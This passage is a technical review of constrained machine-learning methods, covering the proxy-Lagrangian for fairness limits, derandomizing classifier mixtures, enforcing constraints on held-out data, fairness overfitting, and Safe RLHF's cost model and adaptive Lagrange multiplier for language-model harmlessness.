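Only the learner needs a proxy with a slope. The multiplier player raises or lowers a multiplier based on how much the current model exceeds the limit, which it can find by counting.

Cotter and colleagues therefore give the two players different versions of each constraint. Let g_i be the true violation of limit i and g̃_i a smooth proxy that is never smaller than g_i. The learner minimizes

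λ₀ · loss(h) + Σ λ_i · g̃_i(h),

while the multiplier player maximizes

Σ λ_i · g_i(h).

The weights λ₀, λ₁, …, λ_m are at least zero and add up to 1. When the classifier breaks a true limit, the multiplier player gains by moving weight from the loss to that limit, and the learner responds by reducing the proxy. When the classifier meets every true limit with room to spare, the multiplier player does worse with any weight on a limit, so it moves all the weight to λ₀. The learner then returns to reducing its loss, even if the classifier still violates the proxies.

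The drawback of this design is that one player's loss is no longer the other's gain. Finding an equilibrium in the usual sense is PPAD-complete for such general games, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Cotter and colleagues use a weaker kind of equilibrium that an algorithm can reach. The learner must do nearly as well as the best fixed model in hindsight. The multiplier player must have low swap regret, meaning that it could not have gained much by following a rule such as moving all the weight it placed on the loss to limit 2.

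Low swap regret leads directly to a bound on the true violation. In round t, the weight λ₀ earned the multiplier player nothing. Moving it to limit i would have earned λ₀ · g_i(h_t). Low swap regret means that the average of this quantity over all rounds is at most some small ε_λ. The final mixture draws classifier h_t with a probability proportional to λ₀ in round t, so it favors rounds in which the multiplier player put most of its weight on the loss. Dividing by the average of λ₀, written λ̄₀, gives

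expected true violation of each limit ≤ ε_λ / λ̄₀.

The guarantee for the loss is weaker:

expected loss ≤ (lowest loss of any model that meets the *proxy* limits) + (ε_θ + ε_λ) / λ̄₀,

where ε_θ is the learner's regret. Because the proxies are stricter than the true limits, they may exclude the best models that a developer would accept. On paper, the method is therefore no better than giving the proxy to both players. Cotter and colleagues say so, and argue that the larger set of models allowed by the true limits gives the method room to do better in practice.

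The theorem has other restrictions. If no model meets the proxy limits with a margin, λ̄₀ has no useful lower bound. Even with a margin of 0.05 and a loss that ranges from 0 to 1, λ̄₀ may be as small as about 0.05, so keeping the violation within 1 point requires an ε_λ of about 0.0005. With four limits, the bound on the rounds needed for this is roughly 130 million. The gradient version also assumes that the loss and the proxies are convex in the parameters, which can hold for a linear model but not for a neural network. Another version allows non-convex models but assumes an oracle, and an oracle that could handle the true constraints would make proxies unnecessary. The evidence for the practical method on neural networks therefore has to come from experiments.

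### Equal opportunity on the Adult data

In the main test, Cotter and colleagues trained a linear model on the Adult income data. The constraint is equal opportunity, a weaker form of equalized odds that compares only people with a positive true label, who here are the high earners. The share of high earners the classifier identifies in each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) must be at least 95% of the share it identifies overall. They trained each model for 5,000 steps and saved 100 versions. They used a hinge function, a common approximation made of straight lines, as the proxy. The table shows results on the test data.

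| Method | Models | Error | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Proxy for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 97.5% | 126% | 99.8% |
| Proxy for both players, shrunk | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, shrunk | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

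Without a constraint, the classifier identified Black high earners at only 81.6% of the overall rate. Giving the proxy to both players raised this ratio to 126%, well past the target, and increased the error by 2.1 percentage points. The proxy-Lagrangian, after shrinking, came within a fraction of a point of the target with no loss of accuracy. Shrinking accounts for some of that difference. The difference in error is 1.3 points between the two shrunk mixtures and 1.9 points between the two full ones.

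The overshoot happens because the hinge function underestimates a group's rate when the constraint sets a minimum on it. The hinge function counts a person with score s as min(1, s), while the true rate counts that person as 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80 of a group's 100 high earners have a score of 0.5 and the other 20 have −0.5. The classifier identifies 80% of them, but the hinge measure is (80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5)/100 = 30%. A multiplier player that uses only the hinge measure would keep raising the penalty long after the group's true rate had passed a 75% minimum.

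Because of the same looseness, the models trained with the proxy for both players exceeded the minimum in training by enough to stay above it on the test data. The shrunk proxy-Lagrangian mixture reached exactly the 95.0% minimum for both women and Black people in training, which left no room for sampling error, and it fell slightly short for both on the test data.

A longer companion paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), reports more mixed results. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues repeated the Adult experiment on a different random split and added other experiments, including one with a small neural network on the COMPAS data. They also tried a variant of the proxy-Lagrangian in which the multiplier player has low ordinary regret rather than low swap regret. This variant is simpler but has no guarantee. The table shows test errors and the largest violation of any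 limit. A negative violation means that the model met every limit.

| Method | Adult: error | Adult: violation | COMPAS: error | COMPAS: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.3% | 0.0555 | 31.1% | 0.1082 |
| Proxy for both players, shrunk mixture | 14.4% | 0.0025 | 36.8% | 0.0284 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, shrunk mixture | 14.3% | 0.0559 | 31.7% | 0.0111 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, best single version | 14.4% | 0.0154 | 31.3% | 0.0356 |
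| Simpler variant, best single version | 14.3% | −0.0015 | 31.0% | −0.0085 |

On COMPAS, the proxy-Lagrangian removed most of the violation and lost much less accuracy than using the proxy for both players did. On Adult, its shrunk mixture was no fairer on the test data than an unconstrained classifier. That mixture had a violation of 0.0176 in training and only 0.0023 on a separate validation set, so the test figure is partly noise, and a single test result on this data is weak evidence. The best single version of the simpler variant met every limit on both data sets, so neither the mixture nor the swap-regret rule was necessary in these two cases.

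Developers still need to choose the single version carefully. On a bank-marketing data set with fairness limits for five age groups, the last iterate of training with the proxy for both players predicted the more common outcome for everyone. It satisfied the limits perfectly but was useless as a classifier.

### Proxies that leave the true limit unmet

The hinge proxy made the classifier stricter than necessary because it always overestimates the violation. The linear proxy, which compares the groups' average scores, does not, so it can leave the classifier too lenient. Lohaus and colleagues found that it has almost no influence on the true gap when the model is flexible, because such a model can change a few people's scores without affecting anyone else. Suppose that in group A, 60 of 100 people have a score of 1 and the rest have −1, while in group B only 40 of 100 have a score of 1. The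 average scores are 0.2 and −0.2, and the approval rates are 60% and 40%. If the model raises one approved person in group B from 1 to 41, the average scores become equal and the linear proxy falls to zero, but no decision has changed and the true gap is still 20 points.

In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the true gap and the proxy's value the surrogate-fairness gap. They trace much of it to people whose scores are far from the cut-off, like the person with a score of 41. A sigmoid function limits how much one person can contribute to the proxy by turning every score into a number between 0 and 1.

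But a sigmoid can still hide a large violation. Suppose that every score is 1 or −1. The sigmoid σ counts an approval as 0.73 and a denial as 0.27. If group A has an approval rate of 50% and group B has one of 20%, their sigmoid averages are 0.50 and 0.36. Group B's average is 72% of group A's, but its actual approval rate is only 40% of group A's. A model could therefore meet a 70% minimum on the sigmoid measure and badly fail the same minimum on actual approvals.

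Something similar happened in the experiments of Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. They trained a neural network on Adult and a linear model on the law school data, and required each group's selection rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the other's, as in the four-fifths rule. With an ordinary sigmoid, the true ratio fell far short of the chosen one. When they multiplied the scores by 50 before applying the sigmoid, which makes it so steep that nearly everyone counts as almost 0 or almost 1, the two ratios matched closely. A bound they adapt from Yao and colleagues explains why this helps. If every person's value is within γ of 0 or 1, and the proxy gap is at most ε, the true gap is at most about ε + γ.

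A steep proxy could make training harder because, away from the cut-off, it is nearly as flat as the step function it replaces. The slope of σ(50s) is 12.5 at the cut-off but only about 0.002 at a score of 0.2. Khatti and colleagues report no such difficulty with their training algorithm, which uses more information about the shape of the objective than plain gradient descent. Their main results are for the training data, but they found similar results on test data. Accuracy also depended on how strict the fairness requirements were. On Adult, the network's accuracy was 81.4% with a required ratio of 80%. Adding a second fairness constraint reduced it to 75.7%, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

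Lohaus and colleagues propose another solution, SearchFair, which resembles the proxy-Lagrangian. It trains a classifier with a convex proxy as a penalty, measures the true gap, and adjusts the penalty's weight by binary search. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true gap changes continuously with the weight. So if the classifier favors group A at one weight and group B at another, some weight in between gives a gap of exactly zero. SearchFair produces a single classifier, but it handles only one gap at a time, and the theorem gives no guarantee about accuracy.

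In tests on six data sets, Cotter and colleagues' method was the only baseline that matched SearchFair's fairness. On Adult, however, every method that brought the demographic parity gap near zero produced a classifier that gave nearly everyone the same prediction. Agarwal and colleagues had found a much smaller loss of accuracy on the same data. One likely reason is that their classifiers could use the protected attribute, which Lohaus and colleagues removed.

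SearchFair and the proxy-Lagrangian both use the proxy to train the model and the true measure to set the penalty. Constrained RLHF usually has only the cost model's score, so it uses that for both.

### Replacing the mixture with one classifier

Even a mixture of three models makes random decisions. Cotter and colleagues' 2019 paper on this problem lists several practical objections besides the unequal treatment of identical applicants. Random classifiers are harder to test, debug and visualize, and they complicate the systems that use them. They can also defeat their own purpose. If a spam filter blocks each copy of a message independently with 99% probability, a spammer who sends 300 copies has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

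A deterministic replacement cannot match the mixture's approval probability for each person, because it can only approve or deny. Cotter and colleagues ask instead that it match the mixture's overall rates, such as the approval rate in each group. They prove a lower bound on how closely any deterministic classifier can do this. Let f(x) be the probability that the mixture approves someone with file x. For some measure of performance, the deterministic classifier's rate must differ from the mixture's by at least the largest value, over all files, of

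(share of the group with file x) · min{f(x), 1 − f(x)}.

A deterministic classifier has to approve all or none of the people with identical files. If these people make up 10% of a group and the mixture approves each of them with probability 0.3, the bound is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percentage points. The problem disappears if every file is rare or if the mixture's approval probability for common files is close to 0 or 1.

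The usual way to remove randomness is thresholding, which approves everyone for whom f(x) is above 1/2. This can change the approval rates drastically. If f(x) is 0.51 for everyone, the mixture approves 51% of people and the thresholded classifier approves all of them. For a mixture of two classifiers, thresholding returns the one with more weight. In the example with four classifiers above, this is classifier 3, which meets the limit of 10 points. But if the limit were 12 points, the best mixture would give classifier 2 a weight of 2/3, and thresholding would return classifier 2, whose gap of 14 points exceeds the limit.

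Hashing preserves the rates much better. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns a file into a random-looking number. The deterministic classifier scales this number to between 0 and 1 and approves the applicant if f(x) is at least the scaled number. The same file always gets the same answer, and among many different files with f(x) = 0.51, about 51% are approved. Cotter and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the number of distinct files grows. With four rates to preserve, a 5% chance of failure and equally common files, their bound on the error is about 4.5 percentage points for 10,000 files and 0.45 points for a million.

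They compared these methods on six data sets. In one task, a model needed nearly the same true positive rate for a protected group as for everyone, at each of four false positive rates. This required 24 constraints, but the trained mixtures contained only three to five classifiers. Thresholding did poorly on three of the six data sets. On the law school data, it changed the fairness measure by 0.11 on test examples, compared with 0.03 for hashing. The best single classifier from training violated the constraints much more than the mixture did, unlike in the Adult and COMPAS experiments, which had only four constraints each. A single classifier may therefore be a good substitute for a mixture only when there are few constraints.

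A serious drawback of hashing is that a tiny change in a file produces an unrelated number. Two applicants who differ by one dollar of income can get opposite decisions even when the mixture would approve them with the same probability. The spammer can still succeed by adding a different number of spaces to each copy. Cotter and colleagues suggest grouping similar files into clusters and hashing the cluster instead of the file. Larger clusters make decisions for similar people more consistent but preserve the rates less well.

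They also propose variable binning, which divides each cluster among the classifiers in the mixture in proportion to their weights. It usually worked about as well as hashing while using fewer divisions. One exception was a task predicting the toxicity of Wikipedia comments, in which the model's scores had to have a similar distribution for comments containing the word "gay" and for all comments. On test data, variable binning changed the fairness measure by 0.18, while hashing changed it by only 0.01.

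Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing can treat similar people very differently. They construct a group of very similar people. The original classifier approves half of them with a probability just above 1/2 and the other half with a probability just below, so it treats everyone almost alike. After hashing, any two of them get different decisions about half the time, as they would if a coin toss decided each case.

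The developer can avoid this problem by drawing a single random threshold r between 0 and 1 and approving everyone for whom f(x) ≥ r. Two people with similar probabilities then almost always get the same decision. The approval rate is right on average over many draws of r, but it can be far off for the one draw the developer makes. If f(x) is 0.51 for everyone, for example, the developer approves either the whole population or nobody.

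Wu and colleagues combine the two approaches with locality-sensitive hashing, in which similar files usually get the same hash value. Everyone with the same value shares a threshold, which is unrelated to the thresholds for other values. Suppose the original classifier's approval probabilities for any two people differ by at most α · d + β, where d is the distance between their files on a scale from 0 to 1. After the conversion, the two get different decisions with probability at most (α + 1/2) · d + β + ε, where ε can be made small. In one example with α = 1 and β = 0, there is at least a 75% chance that the new classifier gives the same decision to at least 76% of pairs within a distance of 0.05. The group rates stay close to the original as long as people are spread over many hash values. The method still requires someone to decide what makes two applicants similar, and it works only for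 distance measures that have a suitable hash function.

There are also reasons to keep the randomness. Cotter and colleagues note that people often accept a lottery as fair, whatever their own result, when they trust how it works. A hash function makes the outcome repeatable but doesn't give the losing applicant a better reason for it, and the paper credits the computer scientist Nathan Srebro for the point that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one is not necessarily an improvement. Random decisions can also make some manipulation less rewarding. If the approval probability changes gradually as the file changes, a small alteration improves an applicant's chance only slightly, whereas under a fixed cut-off it can turn a certain denial into a certain approval.

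## Enforcing constraints on a separate data set (2018)

In the Adult experiment, the shrunk proxy-Lagrangian mixture met its minimum exactly for two groups in training but fell short for both on the test data. This can happen even when new examples come from the same population as the training data. To address this, Cotter and colleagues proposed in their 2018 paper on constraint generalization that the model be trained on one half of the data and the limits checked on the other half.

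### Why a limit breaks on new data

Constrained training tends to push a model up to its limit, because staying well inside it usually reduces accuracy. Suppose the limit is a gap of 5 percentage points, and training ends with a measured gap of exactly 5. The measured gap differs from the population gap by some sampling error. If this error were equally likely to go either way, the population gap would exceed the limit about half the time.

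The odds are usually worse than that, because the learner searches through many classifiers for one that appears to meet the limit. Suppose that every classifier in a family has a true gap of 10 points and that the sampling error has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Any one classifier has a 2.3% chance of appearing to meet the 5-point limit, but the chance that at least one of 100 classifiers with independent errors appears to meet it is 90%. Training would return such a classifier, and its gap on new data would be about 10 points. A more flexible model gives the learner more classifiers to choose from, which weakens the guarantees for ordinary constrained training.

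### Two players with different data

Developers choose settings such as the learning rate by comparing them on separate validation data, because comparing them on the training data would favor whichever setting overfits most. Cotter and colleagues choose the multipliers in the same way. They keep the two players' objectives from the proxy-Lagrangian, though smooth proxies are now optional. But the learner computes its objective on the training half of the data, and the multiplier player measures the true violations on the validation half.

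Suppose the limit is 5 points and the current classifier has a gap of 4 points on the training half and 8 points on the validation half. The multiplier player uses the validation half, so it increases the penalty, whereas it would relax the penalty if it used only the training half. The learner then has to reduce the training gap further, until the validation gap is also within the limit.

The idea extends a 2017 method by Woodworth and colleagues, which trains a predictor on one data set and then learns a small correction on another. That method works only for equalized odds, where adjusting a few numbers can make any classifier fair. The two-player version works for any constraint that limits an average.

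### Why the size of the model drops out

The validation data influence the learner only through the multipliers. The loss and the m limits have m + 1 weights that add up to 1, so only m numbers can vary, whether the model has ten parameters or a billion. Cotter and colleagues turn this observation into a bound in four steps:

1. Round the weights to the nearest point on a grid. A grid on which no set of weights is more than a distance r from a grid point needs at most (5/r)^m points.
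2. For each grid point, let an oracle find the best classifier on the training half. The oracle must always return the same classifier for the same weights.
3. This gives a list of at most (5/r)^m classifiers, which depends only on the training half. The validation data can affect which classifiers on the list the algorithm visits, but not which ones are on it.
4. For one fixed classifier, the chance of a large sampling error on the validation half shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Adding up this chance over the whole list and all m limits gives the chance that any of the measurements is far off.

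With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured violation is then within

B · √( (m · ln(10B̃/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n) )

of its true value. Here n is the number of validation examples, and ε sets how finely the grid divides the weights. B is the range of values that one example can contribute to a constraint, and B̃ is the largest value of the loss or a proxy on one example. If B and B̃ are 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 5%, then 10,000 validation examples give a bound of 4.0 percentage points for four limits and 8.5 points for twenty.

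Small groups remain a problem because B grows as a group's share of the data shrinks. If the relevant members make up 5% of the examples, B is 20, and the bound for four limits rises above 80 points.

### What the assumptions do

The bound limits only the difference between the validation data and the population. Whether the violation on the validation data is itself small is another matter, and here the size of the model returns. The proxy-Lagrangian's bound on the expected true violation, ε/λ̄₀, gains a term G_val for the sampling error bounded above. As before, λ̄₀ is the average weight on the loss, and the guarantee needs a feasibility margin to keep it well above zero. If some model meets every limit by a margin of γ, then

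λ̄₀ ≥ (γ − ρ − 2ε − 2G_train − G_val) / (γ + range of the loss).

Here ρ is the oracle's error, and G_train is the largest sampling error on the training half for any model in the family. This error grows with the model's flexibility. With a margin of 5 points, G_train must be below 2.5 points for the formula to guarantee anything, which is hard to achieve with a large neural network. The guarantee for accuracy also contains G_train. In practice, a developer can watch λ₀ during training, since a value that stays near zero is a sign that the learner cannot meet the limits.

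The list of classifiers is finite because the oracle is consistent, and it contains a good classifier because the oracle is near-optimal. Cotter and colleagues call the need for such an oracle unrealistic and give a second algorithm that uses gradient descent instead. For this algorithm, they assume that the loss and the proxies are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward at least as much as some fixed parabola. Each choice of weights then has a single best model, and a small change in the weights changes that model only slightly. Every model produced during training is therefore close to one on the finite list.

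Neural networks are not strongly convex. The bound for the second algorithm also requires the true constraints to change gradually with the parameters, but an individual decision jumps from denial to approval. So neither theorem covers a neural network trained by gradient descent under a limit on approval rates, and Cotter and colleagues present the versions they tested as heuristics.

### A recall target on simulated data

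The first test uses artificial data designed to cause overfitting. Cotter and colleagues drew 1,000 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in a plane, and the classifier had to tell which cloud each point came from. Its recall (true positive rate) had to be at least 97%. Each point's features measured how close it was to each of another 1,000 points, and a parameter σ controlled how quickly this measure fell with distance. When σ is small, a linear model on these features behaves almost as if it copied the label of the nearest known point, so it overfits badly.

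They split the data into equal parts for training, validation and testing, and averaged the results over ten splits. The baseline gave both players the combined training and validation parts, so both methods used the same total amount of data. The two-data-set method consistently came closer to the recall target on the test data, at a slight loss of accuracy. Its advantage was smallest for a linear model and grew with network size, up to the largest network tested, which had 100 hidden units. This agrees with the theory, since only the baseline's bound on the violation depends directly on the model's flexibility.

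### Four real data sets

| Data set | Model | Training examples | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Linear | 1,459 | False positive rate in each of 8 groups no higher than overall |
| Business Entity Resolution | Lattice (a learned look-up table) | 11,560 | Recall of at least 95% in 16 countries and for chain and non-chain businesses; one limit on a difference in accuracy |
| Adult | Neural network | 32,561 | Rate of positive predictions in each of 4 groups at least 80% of the overall rate |
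| COMPAS | Neural network | 4,110 | Share of reoffenders flagged in each of 4 groups at most 5% higher than overall |

Business Entity Resolution is a private Google data set for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. Cotter and colleagues made the neural networks larger than necessary, with 50 hidden units, so that they would overfit. For the two-data-set method they split the training examples in half at random, and they averaged all results over 100 splits. The next table shows results on the test data for their Algorithm 3, a simple gradient version of the proxy-Lagrangian. The violation shown is again the largest across all the limits, so a negative value means the model met them all.

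| Data set | No constraint: error | Violation | One data set: error | Violation | Two data sets: error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.142 | 0.300 | 0.173 | 0.022 | 0.199 | −0.008 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 0.156 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.073 | 0.221 | 0.072 |
| Adult | 0.156 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.169 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.353 | 0.046 | 0.353 | 0.038 | 0.378 | 0.004 |

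COMPAS shows most clearly how overfitting can disable a constraint. Even the unconstrained network exceeded the limit by only 0.004 on the training data, so a multiplier player that used the same data had almost nothing to correct, and the ordinary method produced nearly the same classifier as no constraint at all. Separate data exposed the real violation to the multiplier player, and the final violation on the test data was only 0.007 higher than on the validation half. This gap is far smaller than the theoretical bound for a validation set of this size, which is about 0.09 even if B is 1.

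The method added between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points of error on the three data sets where it worked. Part of this increase probably comes from actually meeting the limits, but part must come from giving the learner half as many examples. On COMPAS, the error on the learner's own data fell from 21.6% to 15.4% while the test error rose, which suggests that the network memorized the smaller sample more thoroughly. On Adult, the method improved compliance with the limit by only 0.6 points while adding 1.3 points of error, a poor trade unless the limit is a legal requirement. A developer could instead train on all the data with a slightly stricter limit, which Cotter and colleagues did not test. Choosing how much stricter to make it would still require some held-out data.

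The method failed on Business Entity Resolution. Algorithm 3 did not meet the limits even on the validation half, where the violation was 0.040. Algorithm 4, a variant closer to the ordinary Lagrangian, reduced the violation on the validation half to 0.003, but the violation on the test data was still 0.041, compared with 0.042 with a single data set. The error also rose from 23.2% to 26.7%. A likely reason is that there are 19 limits, and some of the 16 countries may have few examples in a validation half of 5,780. If a country has 100 matching pairs and a true recall of 95%, its measured recall has a standard error of about 2 points, and the table reports the worst of the 19 violations.

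The averages over 100 splits also hide some uncertainty, because the splits changed the training and validation halves but not the test set. The Communities and Crime test set contains only 499 communities, so its figures could easily be off by a point or two. Because the algorithm checks the validation half repeatedly, the violation there is a biased measure of the final model's violation. An unbiased measure requires a third set of examples that training never used, and held-out safety tests for language models follow the same principle.

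### Fairness overfitting in large networks

In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in much larger networks, which they trained to classify celebrity photographs from the CelebA data set. The difference between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error. A model's accuracy can therefore generalize well while its fairness does not, in part because a fairness measure gives small subgroups as much influence as large ones.

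In the extreme case, a model fits every training label. Its true positive rate is then 100% in every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the training data regardless of how it performs on new data. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed this using Fairlearn's version of the reduction and three tree-based models with default settings. All three had perfect accuracy and no gap in true positive rate between groups on the training data, but gaps of 7.5 to 11.8 percentage points on the test data.

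A separate data set would reveal this violation, but raising λ might not fix it. If a model can fit any labels, changing the example weights has no effect until a penalty is large enough to flip a label, and then the labels of all qualified people in the group flip at once. Delaney and colleagues avoid this by leaving the trained model unchanged and choosing a separate cut-off for each group on validation data. This reduced the test gaps to between 1.1 and 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Like the multipliers, the cut-offs are only a few numbers, so they have little capacity to overfit. The method requires knowing or estimating each person's group when making a decision, and its search time grows exponentially with the number of groups.

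Held-out data offer much less protection if the whole network can adapt to them. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a large network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and compared its AUC for men and women. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. The average gap on the test set was 0.047 without a fairness penalty. When they applied one of three penalties to held-out data instead of the training data, the gap was 0.054, 0.062 or 0.091, depending on the penalty. They suggest that the network overfitted the held-out data and that the penalties were poor proxies for the gap in AUC.

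This result doesn't contradict the bound of Cotter and colleagues, because in their setting the held-out data determine only the m multipliers, while here such data shaped millions of network parameters. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an intermediate solution of adjusting only the network's last layer for fairness. The X-ray result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test set has only 234 images. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the average gap was between 0.005 and 0.011 with or without a penalty.

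Another remedy, from Deng and colleagues, changes the loss so that the network must classify examples from small subgroups correctly by a wider margin. The margin for a class is inversely proportional to the fourth root of its effective sample size, so a class with a sixteenth of the effective examples gets twice the margin. Combining this loss with an existing fair-training algorithm made fairness carry over to new data significantly better.

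Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested several fairness penalties with neural networks on COMPAS. Fairness was always worse on new data than in training, especially with few training examples, and some penalties doubled this difference. Their bound on the difference grows with how much information the model retains about its training data and with the imbalance between the groups. They therefore drew half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples, this reduced the demographic parity gap between men and women on test data from 0.098 to 0.008 for one penalty and from 0.026 to 0.003 for another, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for a third. Less overfitting may not fully explain these improvements, because without balanced batches the first penalty left a gap of about 0.10 with both 250 and 2,500 examples, and a gap due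 to overfitting should shrink with more data.

But overfitting is not inevitable. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict income from US census data, with limits on how far the loss for each of five marital-status groups could differ from the average. Networks trained with a fixed penalty met all the limits in training but eventually broke one on the test data, while those trained with three constrained-training algorithms kept close to the limits. None of these algorithms is guaranteed to converge for neural networks in general.

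Held-out data also have to resemble the cases the model will be used on. In another experiment, Cherepanova and colleagues trained a face-recognition network to separate women's faces by a wider margin, because it recognized women less accurately than men. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people who were in the training data, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people who were not.

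## Safe RLHF: a harmfulness cost with an adaptive multiplier (2023)

Harmfulness cannot be counted exactly, as a gap between groups can, so for Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues at Peking University collected human judgments of harm and trained a network to imitate them. They then trained a language model to be helpful while limiting the average harm score the network gave its responses. The method produced three models, Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3, which researchers still use as baselines.

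### Separate judgments of help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators pick the better of two responses, which is hard when the request is dangerous. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a complete, well-organized answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. To pick one, an annotator must decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different annotators will decide differently.

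Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the judgments in two stages. Annotators first checked each prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech
- discrimination
- violence
- financial and property crime
- privacy violations
- drugs and weapons
- non-violent unethical behavior
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
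- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A response counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotators then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. In the example, the complete answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

About 200 people applied to be annotators, and 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Separating the two judgments helped, but annotators still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgments, which the constraint depends on entirely.

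### A cost model with a fixed zero

The cost model has the same design as a reward model and starts from LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. Let y₁ be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and y₂ the other one. The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. For each pair, training minimizes

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x, y₂)).

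The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry ranking loss. The two classification terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below zero.

The classification terms fix the zero point of the cost. Suppose both responses are harmful, with costs of 2 and 1. The ranking term is then 0.31 and the classification terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.75. Subtracting 1.5 from both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged but raises the classification terms to 0.47 and 0.97 and the total to 1.76.

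Dai and colleagues also interpret the classification terms as rankings. For each prompt, they imagine a response y₀ on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is then σ(C(x, y) − 0) = σ(C(x, y)). A cost of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, a cost of zero to 50% and a cost of −3 to 5%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the ranking term also affects the scores.

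Both kinds of term were useful. When the team used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, probably because a classifier's labels don't distinguish mildly harmful responses from very harmful ones. The policy therefore gets less guidance on how to improve.

On test data, the first cost model gave 95.6% of responses a cost with the correct sign. The figures were 84.5% and 85.9% for the second- and third-round models, whose data included prompts written to provoke harmful responses. All three models ranked about three-quarters of pairs correctly.

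### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues state their aim as

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy generates,

where R is the reward model's score. They note that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this. Training sees only a sample of responses, and a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. So they replaced the constraint with a limit on the average:

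maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

This is the most important step in the method because the new constraint limits only the average cost, so it permits harmful responses as long as harmless ones offset them. The constant d is meant to control how often harmful responses occur. Safe RLHF uses d = 0 in the first round and d = 3 in the other two, so the average cost must be at most 0 and then at most −3.

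However, d only loosely limits how often responses are harmful. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 15, the average is −3 and the policy meets the stricter limit. In general, if no response can score below −M, an average of −d guarantees only that the share of responses with a positive cost is at most 1 − d/M. With M = 15 and d = 3, this bound is 80%. The actual share depends on how the costs are distributed, and the constraint limits only their average.

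Later papers describe Safe RLHF's constraint differently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as a limit on average harmfulness. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a limit on the harmfulness of every response, although the algorithm enforces only the average.

Nguyen and colleagues pursue the original aim differently, by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every response labelled unsafe. As the penalty grows, the best policy's probability of an unsafe response falls to zero. A huge penalty makes training unstable, so they edit the preference data instead. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two, and if both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They then train the language model directly on the edited pairs, without a reward model, a cost model or reinforcement learning.

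### How the policy and the multiplier take turns

Safe RLHF trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and PPO estimates how much better or worse than expected each token (a word or part of a word) made the outcome. It then raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly, while limiting how far one update can move the policy.

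The signal that PPO maximizes combines three quantities:

(R − λ · C)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(π/π_ref).

The reward and the cost have equal weight at λ = 1, while at λ = 3 the reward has a quarter of the weight and the cost has three-quarters. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from making the updates larger. The last term is the KL penalty. The team subtracts half of it from the reward and adds half to the cost, so after the weighting its coefficient is β/2 for any λ. Another loss term trains the policy to keep imitating its original instruction data, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities.

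The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d).

The average cost is a moving average of the cost model's scores on recent responses. For Beaver-v3, α is 0.04, d is 3 and λ starts at 1. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit of −3 by 2, so ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.92.

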